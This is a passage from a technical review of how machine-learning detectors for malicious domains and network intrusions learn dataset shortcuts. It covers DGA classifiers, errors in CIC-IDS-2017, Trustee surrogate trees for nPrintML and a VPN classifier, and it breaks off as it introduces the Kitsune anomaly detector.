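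The names that do resolve may not belong to attackers. Security organisations also register generated names and point them to a sinkhole, a server that records which infected machines try to make contact. In Plohmann's data from 2015, 115,079 of about 18.5 million generated names had been registered, 73% of them through takedowns. Le Pochat and colleagues studied the takedown of Avalanche, a criminal hosting service that supported 21 malware families. Of 5,729 registered names that investigators considered in 2017 and 2018, 27% were malicious, 31% already led to sinkholes and 42% belonged to legitimate owners.

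Piras and colleagues found 177,152 malicious names that resolved in a single month, more than Plohmann had found registered across all the DGAs he checked. The comparison is rough because DGArchive grew after 2015, but the number is still odd, since sinkhole operators have reason to register that many names and attackers have little. Piras and colleagues do not report how many of their names led to sinkholes. If many did, the detectors partly learned how security organisations set up their servers, with thousands of names on a few addresses and whatever DNS TTL the operator prefers. Malware that reaches a live controller could look quite different.

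The mix of malware families also affected the name features. A high share of digits pushed the random forest towards "malicious", but a share of about 20% had an even stronger effect. Piras and colleagues suggest this is because some families use no digits. They propose a security policy that would allow names with 20% to 40% digits. This policy would favour shop24.com over google.com, and although it may fit the malware in their recording, it would be a bad rule almost anywhere else.

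### When a low DNS TTL is normal

Piras and colleagues attribute several of the random forest's errors to DNS TTL features. For example, the forest labelled fgc.es benign, although it was on the malicious list. According to SHAP, the number of IP addresses and the lack of a dictionary word pushed the prediction towards "malicious", but the DNS TTL features outweighed them. In another case, DNS TTL features contributed to the forest classifying a benign domain as malicious.

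Some of these errors may be in the labels. Another "malicious" domain that the forest labelled benign was mobile.de, a large German car marketplace. Generated names sometimes match legitimate ones, and Plohmann found that this happens mostly with short names and names made from words. If fgc.es is also a legitimate site, its DNS TTL features led the forest to the right answer, and the SHAP values explain a correct decision.

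A low DNS TTL means only that the domain's owner wants to be able to redirect visitors quickly. An attacker wants this in case defenders seize a machine, and a busy website wants it so that a load balancer, which distributes visitors among servers, can steer them away from one that has failed. Piras and colleagues also cite research that recommends low DNS TTLs for banks and other security-sensitive services.

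A domain's owner sets its DNS TTL, so the value is the same for everyone who looks it up, but networks differ in which domains their users look up. Suppose that 60% of malicious domains and 20% of benign ones on the training network have a low TTL, with equal numbers of each class. A domain with a low TTL is then malicious 75% of the time. If the detector moves to a bank where 80% of benign domains have a low TTL and nothing else changes, a domain with a low TTL is malicious 43% of the time and one with a high TTL 67% of the time, so a low TTL is now evidence that a domain is benign.

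The sensor's position can also change what these features mean. When a DNS server answers from its cache, it gives the time left before the cached record expires, so repeated answers for one popular domain contain many different values. EXPOSURE's original recordings contained answers from the domains' own servers, before any caching. A detector trained on one kind of recording could misclassify domains in the other.

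Piras and colleagues recommend using fewer DNS TTL features, partly because attackers can set the TTL themselves. Bilge, Sen and colleagues (2014), in a longer paper also called *EXPOSURE*, had already tried a smaller set. They searched 26 features for the best combination and settled on 14, keeping only three of the nine DNS TTL features and dropping the average. The false-alarm rate fell by almost half, but they measured this by cross-validation on their own data, which cannot show whether the smaller set transfers better.

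### Did the study show that context matters?

Piras and colleagues had one month of data from one network and no second deployment, so their claim about deployment context relies on what other researchers have written about banks and load balancers. The claim is plausible, and their own data contained benign domains with low DNS TTLs, but they did not measure how many false alarms the detector would raise at a bank. The other 15 features might have prevented most of them.

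Their claim about training context has more support, but the SHAP rankings are weak evidence for it because the differences came from training different models on the same traffic. To isolate the effect of training context, they would have had to train the same model on different traffic. On a small scale, they could have trained one random forest on traffic from 5 January and another on traffic from 14 January, compared their SHAP rankings, and tested each on the other day's traffic. They report only that performance was worse on 5 January, which could be because there were too few malicious examples to learn from.

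Training on the deployment network, as Bilge and colleagues originally did, would avoid part of the problem, because the benign examples would include a bank's usual domains. They reported no false alarms in two weeks at the internet provider, though they judged this largely by looking up the flagged domains in a commercial rating service. They also acknowledge that a network with no infected machines provides no malicious domains for local training.

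## Classifiers that judge a domain name without its context

Piras and colleagues discarded failed lookups and measured the DNS traffic around the remaining domains. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany instead kept only the failed lookups and gave their classifiers nothing but the domain name. Such a classifier needs no record of which machine looked up what, so it takes little computation and reveals little about users. Published accuracies exceed 99.9%.

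*False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) used feature attribution to find out why these classifiers scored so high. It found that a leading classifier relied heavily on features that had little to do with how malware generates names, and that attackers could exploit this with almost no effort.

### Failed lookups from a university

The malicious names came from DGArchive, which by then held about 123 million names from 106 DGAs. The benign names came from one month of failed lookups at RWTH Aachen in autumn 2017, about 35 million different names from offices, student residences and a hospital. Typing errors and faulty software can both cause failed lookups. Drichel and Meyer removed any name that was also in DGArchive and labelled the rest benign. They kept failed lookups recorded at the engineering company Siemens in April 2019 for a final test.

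They preferred failed lookups to a list of popular websites as a source of benign names because most generated names are unregistered. If every benign name were registered, a classifier could learn to tell registered names from unregistered ones instead of benign names from generated ones.

The classifier was a ResNet, a type of convolutional neural network. Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues had adapted it to domain names in *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020). It takes a name as a sequence of characters and learns its own features. A small version labels the name benign or malicious, and a larger one also predicts which DGA produced it.

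Drichel and Meyer sampled up to 20,000 names per DGA and the same total number of benign names. They used half of this data to train and test four copies of each model, and the other half to explain them. The small version reproduced the published results, with 99.86% accuracy, 99.98% recall and a false-alarm rate (the share of benign names it flagged) of 0.26%.

### Choosing among 20 attribution methods

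Here an attribution method scores each character of a name. Drichel and Meyer compared 20 methods on the larger model, including integrated gradients and 12 variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

The main test removed up to ten of the characters that an explanation method scored highest and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell. A faster fall meant a better method. The test used both deletion and replacement with a blank symbol because each has a drawback. Deletion shortens the name, and the model may use length. Replacement produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients did best with deletion, while B-cos, which requires changes to the model itself, did best with blanks.

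They also preferred methods that highlighted few characters and gave similar explanations for all four copies of the model. No method was best on every criterion, so they used five and looked for recurring patterns. They eventually dropped B-cos, because its explanations were not different enough to justify the loss of accuracy, and found that one of the propagation variants sometimes failed. Of the three methods they still recommended, integrated gradients highlighted the fewest characters, and they used it in the analysts' display described below.

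Drichel and Meyer used the attributions to form hypotheses, which they then tested. For example, all five methods often highlighted the dots in a name. The researchers guessed that the model was using dots to infer a name's length and number of parts, so they compared the two classes on both properties and ran the model on artificial names of different lengths.

### Five biases and their origins

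| Property | Benign training names | Malicious training names |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Some far longer than 59 characters | At most 59 characters |
| Dots | 7.12 on average, at most 35 | 1.08 on average, at most 2 |
| "www." at the start | 3,382 names | 183 names |
| Top-level domain (the ending, such as .com) | 274 endings found only in this class | 115 endings found only in this class |
| Validity and variety | 7.64% invalid; some groups specific to the university | All valid |

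These differences probably come from how the two classes were collected. The malicious names are raw output from the algorithms, usually one string plus an ending from a short list. The benign names are whatever machines at the university looked up, including mistyped web addresses and names that antivirus programs query to check files. That would explain the extra dots, the "www." and the invalid names.

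Most of these differences would appear on other networks too, since people mistype addresses and run antivirus software everywhere. The clearest local artefact is the university's own domain, which appeared in some of the benign names. A classifier could learn to recognise that domain, but this would not help it classify names at Siemens.

An experiment with the Mirai malware shows how much the ending mattered. Mirai uses one algorithm with three endings, .online, .support and .tech. Drichel and Meyer retrained the classifier without Mirai's names and then tested it on them. It caught every .online and .tech name but missed every .support name. Without Mirai, the training data contained no .support names, and the classifier tended to label unfamiliar endings benign. The data contained no .tech names either, and the classifier caught those largely by luck. The attributions showed that it was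 reacting to the last two letters, which match the Swiss ending .ch, and .ch appeared in 2,063 malicious names and only 51 benign ones.

The biases also made evasion easy. Drichel and Meyer made one trivial change to the malicious names that the classifiers had caught, and the classifiers then labelled 74% of them benign. Three years earlier, the same design had seemed robust because, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught more than 98% of the names from each of two algorithms that other researchers had designed to evade detection.

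### Accuracy without the biases

An attacker has to register one part of a domain name, such as "example" in www.example.com, but can freely choose what comes before and after it. Drichel and Meyer therefore trained classifiers on the registered part alone. They also removed invalid names and kept only one name for each registered part, so that names from a single organisation could not dominate the benign class. They measured the effect of these changes separately.

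| Training and test data | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original full names | 99.86% | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Valid full names, one per registered part | 96.92% | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| Same, without the ending | 95.42% | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| Same, without the parts before the registered one | 93.08% | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Registered part only | 89.14% | 88.82% | 10.54% |

The first step changed which names were in the data without shortening any of them, and the false-alarm rate rose sixteenfold. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024), reports that the university's 35 million names contained only about 125,000 usable registered parts, or one for every 280 names. A random split would therefore put names with the same registered part in both the training and test sets. As with the attack campaigns in CIC-IDS2017,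 much of the original score came from testing on near-copies of the training data.

The later steps removed real information as well as biases. Two DGAs, Redyms and Ud3, became undetectable when the classifier had only the registered part. Drichel and Meyer accept that endings are a valid clue in the data but object that attackers can change them at will. Some length bias also remained, because benign registered parts still tended to be somewhat longer.

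### Tests on a second network

In 2020, before anyone had identified these biases, Drichel and colleagues tested the full-name classifier across networks. They trained it on failed lookups from RWTH Aachen and tested it on those from Siemens, then did the reverse. Accuracy was 99.76% at Siemens and 99.87% at RWTH Aachen, compared with 99.92% in an earlier test within the university. The false-alarm rates were 0.47% and 0.24%, up from 0.15%. They concluded that the classifier generalised very well to unknown networks.

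This cross-network test could not have exposed most of the biases, because the benign names at both sites were failed lookups and the malicious names always came from DGArchive. A rule such as "many dots means benign" would probably work at Siemens for the same reason it worked at the university. A cross-network test reveals a shortcut only if the artefact behind it differs between the networks, and half the data here came from neither network.

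*The More, the Better?* (Drichel, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) found more variation in a larger comparison, with full-name classifiers trained and tested on four networks. For one design, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.32% on the network that supplied the training data and 2.2% on the others. It exceeded 6% when classifiers trained at RWTH Aachen or Siemens were tested on names from an association of 27 Czech research institutions. When a classifier was trained on the association's names, the rate stayed below 0.9% on all four networks, perhaps because those names were so varied.

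The source of the benign names mattered even more. When the researchers took them from a list of popular websites, false-alarm rates on the four networks' failed lookups were between 34% and 60%.

Drichel and Meyer also tested their bias-reduced classifier on a second network. They trained it on the registered parts of domain names from the university in 2017, then ran it on 311 million failed lookups at Siemens in April 2019 and the names that 46 DGAs generated that month. Average recall was 85.7% and the false-alarm rate was 0.51%. Four of the DGAs were unknown when the training data ended. The classifier caught every name from three of them but only 15% of those from the fourth, Nymaim2.

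The 0.51% false-alarm rate in the Siemens test is far lower than the 10.54% measured at the university, but the two tests counted names differently. The university test used each registered part once, whereas the Siemens recording included repeats, so common and easily recognised names counted many times. Even a rate of 0.51% could mean 1.6 million false alarms in a month. Drichel and Meyer say that name-only classifiers were never meant to support a decision based on a single name. An infected machine usually looks up many names, so a security team can wait for several alarms from the same machine.

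There is no good evidence that removing the biases improved transfer. Drichel and Meyer do not report how the original full-name classifier performed on the same Siemens recording. The closest comparison is the 2020 test from the university to Siemens, where the full-name classifier had about the same false-alarm rate and a recall of 99.99%. That test was easier in one respect, because both recordings came from the same weeks. But in another 2020 test, on Siemens data alone, recall was 99.8% after a gap of 17 months. On these figures, removing the biases lowered recall on both networks without reducing false alarms at Siemens. The benefit was protection against attackers who alter their domain names to exploit the biases, which none of these tests measured.

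### Two classifiers and a display for analysts

To avoid missing whole malware families, Drichel and Meyer designed a replacement system that discards invalid names, then runs the bias-reduced classifier and the full-name classifier side by side. If both label a name malicious, a DGA very likely generated it. If only the bias-reduced classifier does, an attacker may be exploiting a bias. If only the full-name classifier does, the name may come from a DGA that is recognisable only by the name's ending or other parts outside the registered part. A third model then predicts which DGA generated the name.

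They describe the system as context-aware, but all three models receive only the name. The context appears in a display that shows security analysts which machine looked up each name, how often, and what else that machine looked up. The display also colours each character by its attribution score. An analyst could use it to tell whether a machine made a single odd lookup or tried hundreds of generated names.

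Drichel and Meyer claim that the system keeps the detection rate of the best classifiers without their biases, but they give no recall or false-alarm rate for the combination. They illustrate the display with invented data and leave its evaluation to future work. The claim is also too strong for families such as Redyms and Ud3, which the bias-reduced classifier misses. Detecting them depends entirely on the full-name classifier and its biases. In 2024, Drichel and colleagues adapted their attacks to a combination of this kind and reliably evaded it, although they assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the models.

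### Biases that the explanations missed

The 2024 study found two more biases in the bias-reduced classifier. The researchers wrote programs to search for names the classifier would wrongly label benign, then looked for features those names shared. Many contained hyphens, which were fairly common in the university's names but almost absent from DGArchive, and many were very long. The classifier missed 99.9% of names designed to exploit the hyphen bias and 96.0% of those designed to exploit the length bias.

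The length bias would have been hard to find by explaining the classifier's output on recorded names, because almost no registered part in either class was longer than 35 characters. Hyphens did appear in those names, and the 2023 attributions had highlighted them as a sign of Redyms. Drichel and Meyer used that finding to improve another classifier but did not list hyphens among the biases.

To reduce these weaknesses, the researchers used adversarial training, which meant retraining the classifier with deceptive names included. It then missed 40.0% of the names that exploited hyphens and 2.4% of those that exploited length, although neither kind had been in the training data. At Siemens, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, its average recall rose slightly, from 69.0% to 73.3%. This is the best sign in these studies that reducing biases can help a classifier transfer, but adversarial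 training changes much else about a model, and the researchers attribute the improvement to its general regularising effect, which discourages overfitting.

Data collection still seemed to be a problem in 2026. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained a classifier on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and reported an F1 of 0.965 on names from 2020 to 2025. They removed endings and the names of hosting services such as blogspot, because these were spread so unevenly between the classes that a model could use them as a shortcut. But they took their benign names from lists of popular websites, the source that had worked so badly in the 2021 comparison, and they did not test on traffic from any network.

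Some of their errors suggest another way a classifier could fail on a new network. The classifier flagged hexieshaanxi, a legitimate Chinese name, and jgpnis, the initials of a Serbian city's public transport service. Lee and colleagues attribute the Chinese error to letter combinations unfamiliar to models trained mostly on English-like names. If they are right, an organisation in China or Serbia could expect more false alarms than these tests indicate.

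*Gravity Falls* (2026) examined a different change, from malware to phishing by text message, and reports that existing detectors did best on domains made of random characters and much worse on those made from dictionary words or imitations of known brands. It warns against treating high scores on the usual malware collections as evidence of robustness. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) had checked 38 papers against nine common assumptions and similarly concluded that most of the approaches rest on a fragile basis.

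## Detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and tested on a campus network

Much attack-detection research relies on the same few public traffic datasets, so a fault in one of them can affect hundreds of detectors. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, describe CIC-IDS-2017 as the most commonly used flow dataset of recent years, with more than 2,300 citations by April 2023. Detectors trained on it often score above 99%.

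Since 2021, several teams have found serious errors in CIC-IDS-2017. Another team developed Trustee, an algorithm that extracts surrogate decision trees, and used it to look for shortcuts in published detectors. One of the detectors, trained on CIC-IDS-2017, did very badly on traffic from a university campus.

### Five days of staged traffic

According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the recording ran from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Software imitated the web browsing, email and file transfers of 25 users on a network of 12 machines. The four attacking machines were on a separate network. One ran Kali, a version of Linux for security testing, and three ran Windows.

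| Day | Attacks | Attacking machines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | None |
| Tuesday | Password guessing on file-transfer and remote-login servers | Kali |
| Wednesday | Four denial-of-service tools, Heartbleed | Kali |
| Thursday | Web attacks, infiltration | Kali, then an infected machine inside the network |
| Friday | Botnet, port scans, distributed denial of service | Kali, then the three Windows machines |

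A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overloads a server so that other people can't use it, and a distributed one (DDoS) does so from several machines at once.

Nearly all the attacks came from an outside network, while the simulated users were on the inside network. The firewall between them also rewrote addresses, so all attacks on the web server appeared to come from the same address, 172.16.0.1. Catillo and colleagues point out that when attacks pass through a single border router, simply checking addresses can separate them from normal traffic. Careful researchers delete the addresses before training, but the packets still contain other traces of the attackers' location.

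### Errors in the flow records and labels

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) compared the flow records with the original packets. The largest error came from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the packets into flow records. In TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, a connection ends only after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to signal that it has finished sending. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets became a second flow with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

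A leftover usually contains two closing packets and no attack. But the attack tools produced different kinds of leftovers, and a random forest learned to distinguish them using four features that had little to do with what the attacks did, including the total length of the packet headers.

The labels were also flawed. The dataset's makers labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during a scheduled attack, without checking its content. Many of these flows contained no data from the attacker. For example, the infected machines in the botnet recording repeatedly tried to contact their controller, which rejected about two attempts in three. The random forest learned to recognise botnet traffic by the reset packets that signal a failed connection, and its recall was only 45%. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flow records and stopped counting empty connections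 as attacks, recall rose to 99%. Botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738, and cross-site scripting flows fell from 652 to 27.

More than a fifth of the records needed rebuilding or relabelling, but overall accuracy was 99% both before and after these corrections because benign traffic and a few large attack classes dominate the average.

Some of the attacks in the dataset were faulty. DoS Hulk, the largest attack class, is supposed to exhaust a server by keeping connections open, but the dataset's makers used a version of the tool that signaled the server to close them. Catillo and colleagues add that the dataset's DoS attacks mostly fail against a well-configured server, so a detector that catches nearly all of them may be catching attacks that do little harm.

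Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many more errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor, affecting the attacks, features, documentation and labels. They released a corrected dataset, and their software, *CNS2022 Code*, rebuilds the flow records and labels from the original packets. Two other audits found problems in the extracted flows (Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, 2022, *Network Intrusion Detection*) and in the packet capture (*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*). Campos's results on the original and corrected versions showed that such errors can greatly change a detector's score.

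### Problems that corrected labels cannot fix

Improving the records and labels does not change the traffic that was generated on the testbed. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined the design of seven datasets, including CIC-IDS-2017, in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. In one test, they trained a random forest to separate each attack class from background traffic using one feature at a time, and reported the F1 score of the best feature. In CIC-IDS-2017, the best score was above 0.9 for 11 of the 12 classes they could measure.

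They found few connections between these features and how the attacks worked. In the 2018 dataset, for example, a forest could identify DoS Hulk almost perfectly from the initial TCP window, which is how much data the sender is ready to receive. In the 2017 dataset, a forest using the same feature classified no Hulk flows correctly.

The DoS attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 also all requested the same web page, the default page of the Apache web server. The server sent within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows and in none of the benign flows. A detector could therefore catch almost all of these attacks by the size of that page, but it would miss attacks on other pages.

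This uniformity makes it hard to tell whether a complex detector is better than a simple one. LUCID, a neural network for detecting DDoS attacks, takes 100 values per flow. Flood and colleagues matched its F1 of 0.997 with a random forest that used only the flow's duration and two measures of size. They also reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and, with a few exceptions, found no sign that the researchers had looked at the original packets.

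### How Trustee builds a surrogate tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee to help network operators decide whether to trust a detector. Trustee needs only a dataset, usually the detector's training data, and a way to run the detector on it. The researchers suggest the following starting settings for the algorithm's six steps.

1. Run the detector on every flow in the dataset and record its outputs. These outputs replace the true labels.
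2. Draw a random sample of 30% of the flows and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training part, then compare its outputs with the detector's on the test part. Add the flows on which they disagree to the dataset again, with the detector's outputs as labels, so that later samples contain more of the difficult cases.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 a total of 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
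5. Prune this tree to its top k branches, meaning the k branches that classify the most flows. The suggested k is 10.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 a total of ten times. Of the ten pruned trees, choose the most stable one, which is the one that agrees most often with the others.

For a classifier, fidelity here is the F1 of the tree's outputs, with the detector's outputs taken as the correct answers.

The full tree for one random forest had 899 nodes, too many to follow. Pruning makes the tree readable but lowers its fidelity. A single branch can still describe how the detector handles most of one attack class.

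The last step, choosing the most typical tree, removes outliers caused by an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran the algorithm 50 times on the same forest, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. This step doesn't help if all ten trees leave out the same important feature.

If a detector is right 99.9% of the time, its outputs are almost the same as the true labels, so a decision tree that imitates it is almost the same as one trained on the labels. Jacobs and colleagues selected trees by accuracy instead of fidelity and found no significant difference. A faithful tree therefore shows which features can separate the classes in the dataset, but the detector may be using others. To find out which features the detectors used, they also altered inputs, staged new attacks and recorded traffic on another network.

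### Heartbleed and the open connection

Heartbleed is a flaw in software for encrypted connections. A client can send a server a short "heartbeat" message and claim that it is much longer. A vulnerable server replies with as many bytes as the client claimed to have sent, filling the gap with data from its memory.

CIC-IDS-2017 contains only 11 Heartbleed flows, all from one 20-minute attack. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the dataset's 78 features to recognise benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. They oversampled the rare classes so that all classes were equally common in training. The forest had an F1 of 1.0 for Heartbleed, but the test set contained only three Heartbleed flows.

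In the pruned tree, the first rule labelled a flow Heartbleed if the largest packet from the server was over about 12,000 bytes. Without that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed from everything else almost as well. The packets showed that this worked because the attack tool had kept its connection open between heartbeats, which made the flows unusually long.

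A large reply is part of how Heartbleed works, although the attacker can choose its size. The long connection is an artefact of the dataset, since an attacker can disconnect as soon as the server has leaked some data. Jacobs and colleagues used the same tool to make 1,000 new attacks that disconnected this early. The random forest missed all of them, so its F1 score fell to 0.

The original score had little value because the three test flows were near-copies of the training flows. Flood and colleagues found that the attacker sent exactly 7,920 bytes in eight of the 11 Heartbleed flows, and in all of them after corrections to the flow records.

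The new attacks show that the forest had not learned to recognise Heartbleed in general, but they also cast doubt on whether the tree describes the forest accurately. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the largest packet in the new flows was about as big as before and only the timing had changed much. If so, the tree's first rule would have caught all 1,000 attacks, and the forest must have relied on timing or other features that the rule left out. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023), in slides also called *AI/ML for Network Security*, instead describe the number of bytes from the server as similar to benign traffic. If the largest packet had shrunk too, the rule would have failed along with the forest.

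### IP TTL bits in nPrintML

nPrintML works on packet headers instead of flow records. It turns each header bit in a flow's first five packets into a feature with the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the bit is absent. Software then chooses and tunes a model using the resulting 4,480 features. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced nPrintML's F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017.

Trustee produced a tree with a fidelity of 0.999. Its top rules used two bits of the IP TTL, which normally starts at 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows. Packets from the attacking machines crossed a router before they reached the sensor, so they arrived with a TTL of 63 (00111111 in binary) or 127 (01111111). If packets from inside machines did not cross a router, they arrived with 64 (01000000) or 128 (10000000).

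| Sender | IP TTL on arrival | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux machine inside | 64 | 01000000 |
| Windows machine inside | 128 | 10000000 |
| Kali attacker outside | 63 | 00111111 |
| Windows attackers outside | 127 | 01111111 |

The third digit is 0 for both inside machines and 1 for all the attackers. Among the attackers, the second digit separates Kali from Windows, which identifies the DDoS attack because it was the only one that came from the outside Windows machines. Two bits were therefore enough to detect most attacks and identify the DDoS attack, even though they encode only a machine's location and operating system, not its activity.

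The rule would be useless against an attacker already inside the network. Jacobs and colleagues state that all the attacks came from outside, but the dataset's schedule includes one exception, an infected Windows Vista machine that scanned the other machines on its own network on Thursday afternoon.

Removing the IP TTL did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues set its bits to −1, retrained the model, extracted a new tree, and repeated this with other prominent features until only the bits of the TCP options remained. These optional connection settings often differ between operating systems and attack tools. The model trained on the TCP option bits alone still had an F1 of 0.990.

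They attribute this to spurious correlations, which are easy to find among thousands of features when the traffic has little variety. That seems right, but the remaining bits were only partly artefacts. Every bit of a missing packet is −1, so the option bits also showed whether a flow had fewer than five packets, and the number of packets can be a real sign of an attack.

### Twelve hours of campus traffic

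To test nPrintML on another network, Jacobs and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nobody had staged the attacks in this traffic, so the researchers labelled it using Suricata, an intrusion detection system that raises alerts when traffic matches its rules. Suricata flagged 1,344 flows as DoS attempts and about nine million as port scans. The researchers sampled 1,366 of the port scans, along with 1,337 flows that had raised no alert, which they labelled benign.

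| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| DoS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

The average F1 was 0.282, compared with 0.999 on the original dataset.

A port scan tries many ports on a machine to find out which services are running. The scanner begins each attempt with a SYN packet, the first step in opening a TCP connection. In the data that nPrintML's developers had prepared from CIC-IDS-2017, most port scans consisted of a single SYN packet. The tree's rule for port scans checked whether one option bit of the second packet was −1, which it always is when there is no second packet, so the detector could recognise most scans by their length alone.

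The rule missed most scans on the campus network because they had a second packet. After the first SYN, the scanner sent a reset packet to cancel the connection, which keeps the target from activating its defences against a SYN flood. Jacobs and colleagues note that the original CIC-IDS-2017 packets do not show the single-packet pattern either. The shortcut apparently came from how nPrintML's developers processed the recording.

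The same rule may explain why the detector labelled many DoS attempts as port scans. Jacobs and colleagues write that it labelled most of the campus traffic benign and only a few flows as port scans, but their precision and recall figures imply many more port-scan labels. A recall of 0.143 means about 195 of these labels were correct, and a precision of 0.120 puts the total at about 1,630. Only about 260 benign flows received a wrong label of any kind, so at least 1,170 of the false port scans must have been DoS attempts.

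If these figures are right, the detector raised an alarm for most of the DoS attempts but gave the wrong type of attack. One possible reason for the wrong label is that many of the DoS flows had only one packet, so they met the rule for port scans. An operator who only wanted to know whether traffic was malicious would have found the detector more useful than an F1 of 0 suggests.

The IP TTL rule fits the campus results poorly. Any packet that starts with a TTL of 64 or 128 and crosses between one and 32 routers arrives with a 1 as the third binary digit of its TTL. Jacobs and colleagues recorded traffic just before it reached the campus firewall, where most packets would already have crossed at least one router. The tree's first rule would therefore have labelled nearly every flow an attack, yet the detector labelled about 1,650 of the 4,047 flows benign. The tree had a fidelity of 0.999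 on the training data, but it seems to have described the same detector poorly on campus traffic. Jacobs and colleagues did not report a tree fitted to the detector's outputs on campus traffic, which would have shown whether the detector followed the same rule there.

The campus scores also depend on Suricata's alerts, some of which are false, and Suricata may miss attacks it has no rule for. The DoS attempts it flagged may also have been quite different from the web-server attacks with the same label in CIC-IDS-2017. Jacobs and colleagues did not train a detector on campus traffic for comparison, so part of the low score could come from labels that are hard to predict from five packet headers. But they confirmed a specific cause of the port-scan error in packets from both networks, and it does not depend on how well Suricata detects DoS attacks.

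### A perfect tree for a VPN classifier

Jacobs and colleagues also studied a neural network that detects virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic inside an encrypted connection. It provides the clearest evidence of what a surrogate tree can miss, although it doesn't detect malware. Its input is the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, including information that the recording software adds to the file.

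Trustee's decision tree reproduced all the network's decisions on the test data with only three splits, each on a single byte (43, 47 or 49). All the non-VPN recordings contained Ethernet headers, which carry the sender's and receiver's hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so their remaining bytes appeared at earlier positions. Byte 49 was usually a protocol number in a VPN recording, either 6 or 17. In the other recordings it was part of a hardware address and usually larger. A rule that labelled a session VPN if byte 49 was at most 17 was correct for nearly all sessions.

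To test this explanation, Jacobs and colleagues replaced the three bytes in the VPN recordings with values from non-VPN recordings. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN session, but its F1 did not change. They then altered longer stretches of the input.

| Altered bytes | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
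| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The detector could also have used other shortcuts, such as byte 23, which records the type of network link. This byte was 1 in recordings with an Ethernet header and 101 in those without, so it separated the two classes about as well as the tree's three bytes. A decision tree doesn't need such a byte once other splits have separated the classes. Likewise, a tree for the hypothetical two-feature detector could use A alone and still have perfect fidelity on the training network.

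The tree could therefore predict the classifier's output on the original data, but the classifier could produce the same output without the bytes the tree listed. Removing only those bytes would have left the classifier as dependent on the recording format as before.

The altered inputs are also an imperfect test, because random values in the first 128 bytes produce sessions unlike anything in the training data. A network might fail on them even if it had learned something real about VPNs. The drop to 0.398 shows that the network depended heavily on the start of the file, but not that every useful byte there was an artefact.

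### Finding a bias does not rule out others

Jacobs and colleagues say that finding one bias with Trustee is enough to show that a detector is untrustworthy. They describe proving the absence of such problems as unsolved, so a detector is not shown to be trustworthy just because Trustee finds no bias. When a tree looks suspicious, an expert still has to work out what its features mean and test the detector before concluding that it is biased. A tree with very few features might also mean that the task is easy and needs no machine learning.

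Trustee's developers applied it to seven published models, including the Kitsune anomaly detector, and reported a likely or possible bias in every one. They chose models with public code and data, and warn that these don't represent the whole field. Repeating the analysis after removing suspicious features can reveal further shortcuts, as it did with nPrintML. But each new decision tree that Trustee produces shows only one way to separate the remaining data, so an auditor can't tell from the trees when the list of shortcuts is complete.

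## The Kitsune anomaly detector and the Mirai recording

Most of the detectors discussed so far learned from labelled examples of both benign and malicious traffic. An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic alone and raises an alarm when later traffic looks different. Because it never trains on attacks, it cannot learn to associate them with a Windows XP sandbox or the far side of a router. But it judges all later traffic against the training network's normal traffic, so harmless changes can set it off as easily as attacks.

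Kitsune is a well-known anomaly detector. Its developers tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other household devices. Two other teams later found that packet counts alone explained much of its success on that recording.

### How Kitsune scores a packet

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed Kitsune, a detector small enough to run on a cheap router. They argued that normal traffic differs from place to place, so a detector should learn on the network it protects.

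For each packet, Kitsune computes 23 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two endpoints. These statistics describe packet sizes, packet counts and the gaps between packets. Kitsune computes each one at five decay rates, which set how quickly older packets lose weight, giving 115 features.

The simplest statistic is the packet count, or weight. When a new packet arrives, Kitsune multiplies the old weight by 2^(−λt) and adds 1, where t is the number of seconds since the previous packet. A packet counts half as much after one second if λ = 1, and after 100 seconds if λ = 0.01.

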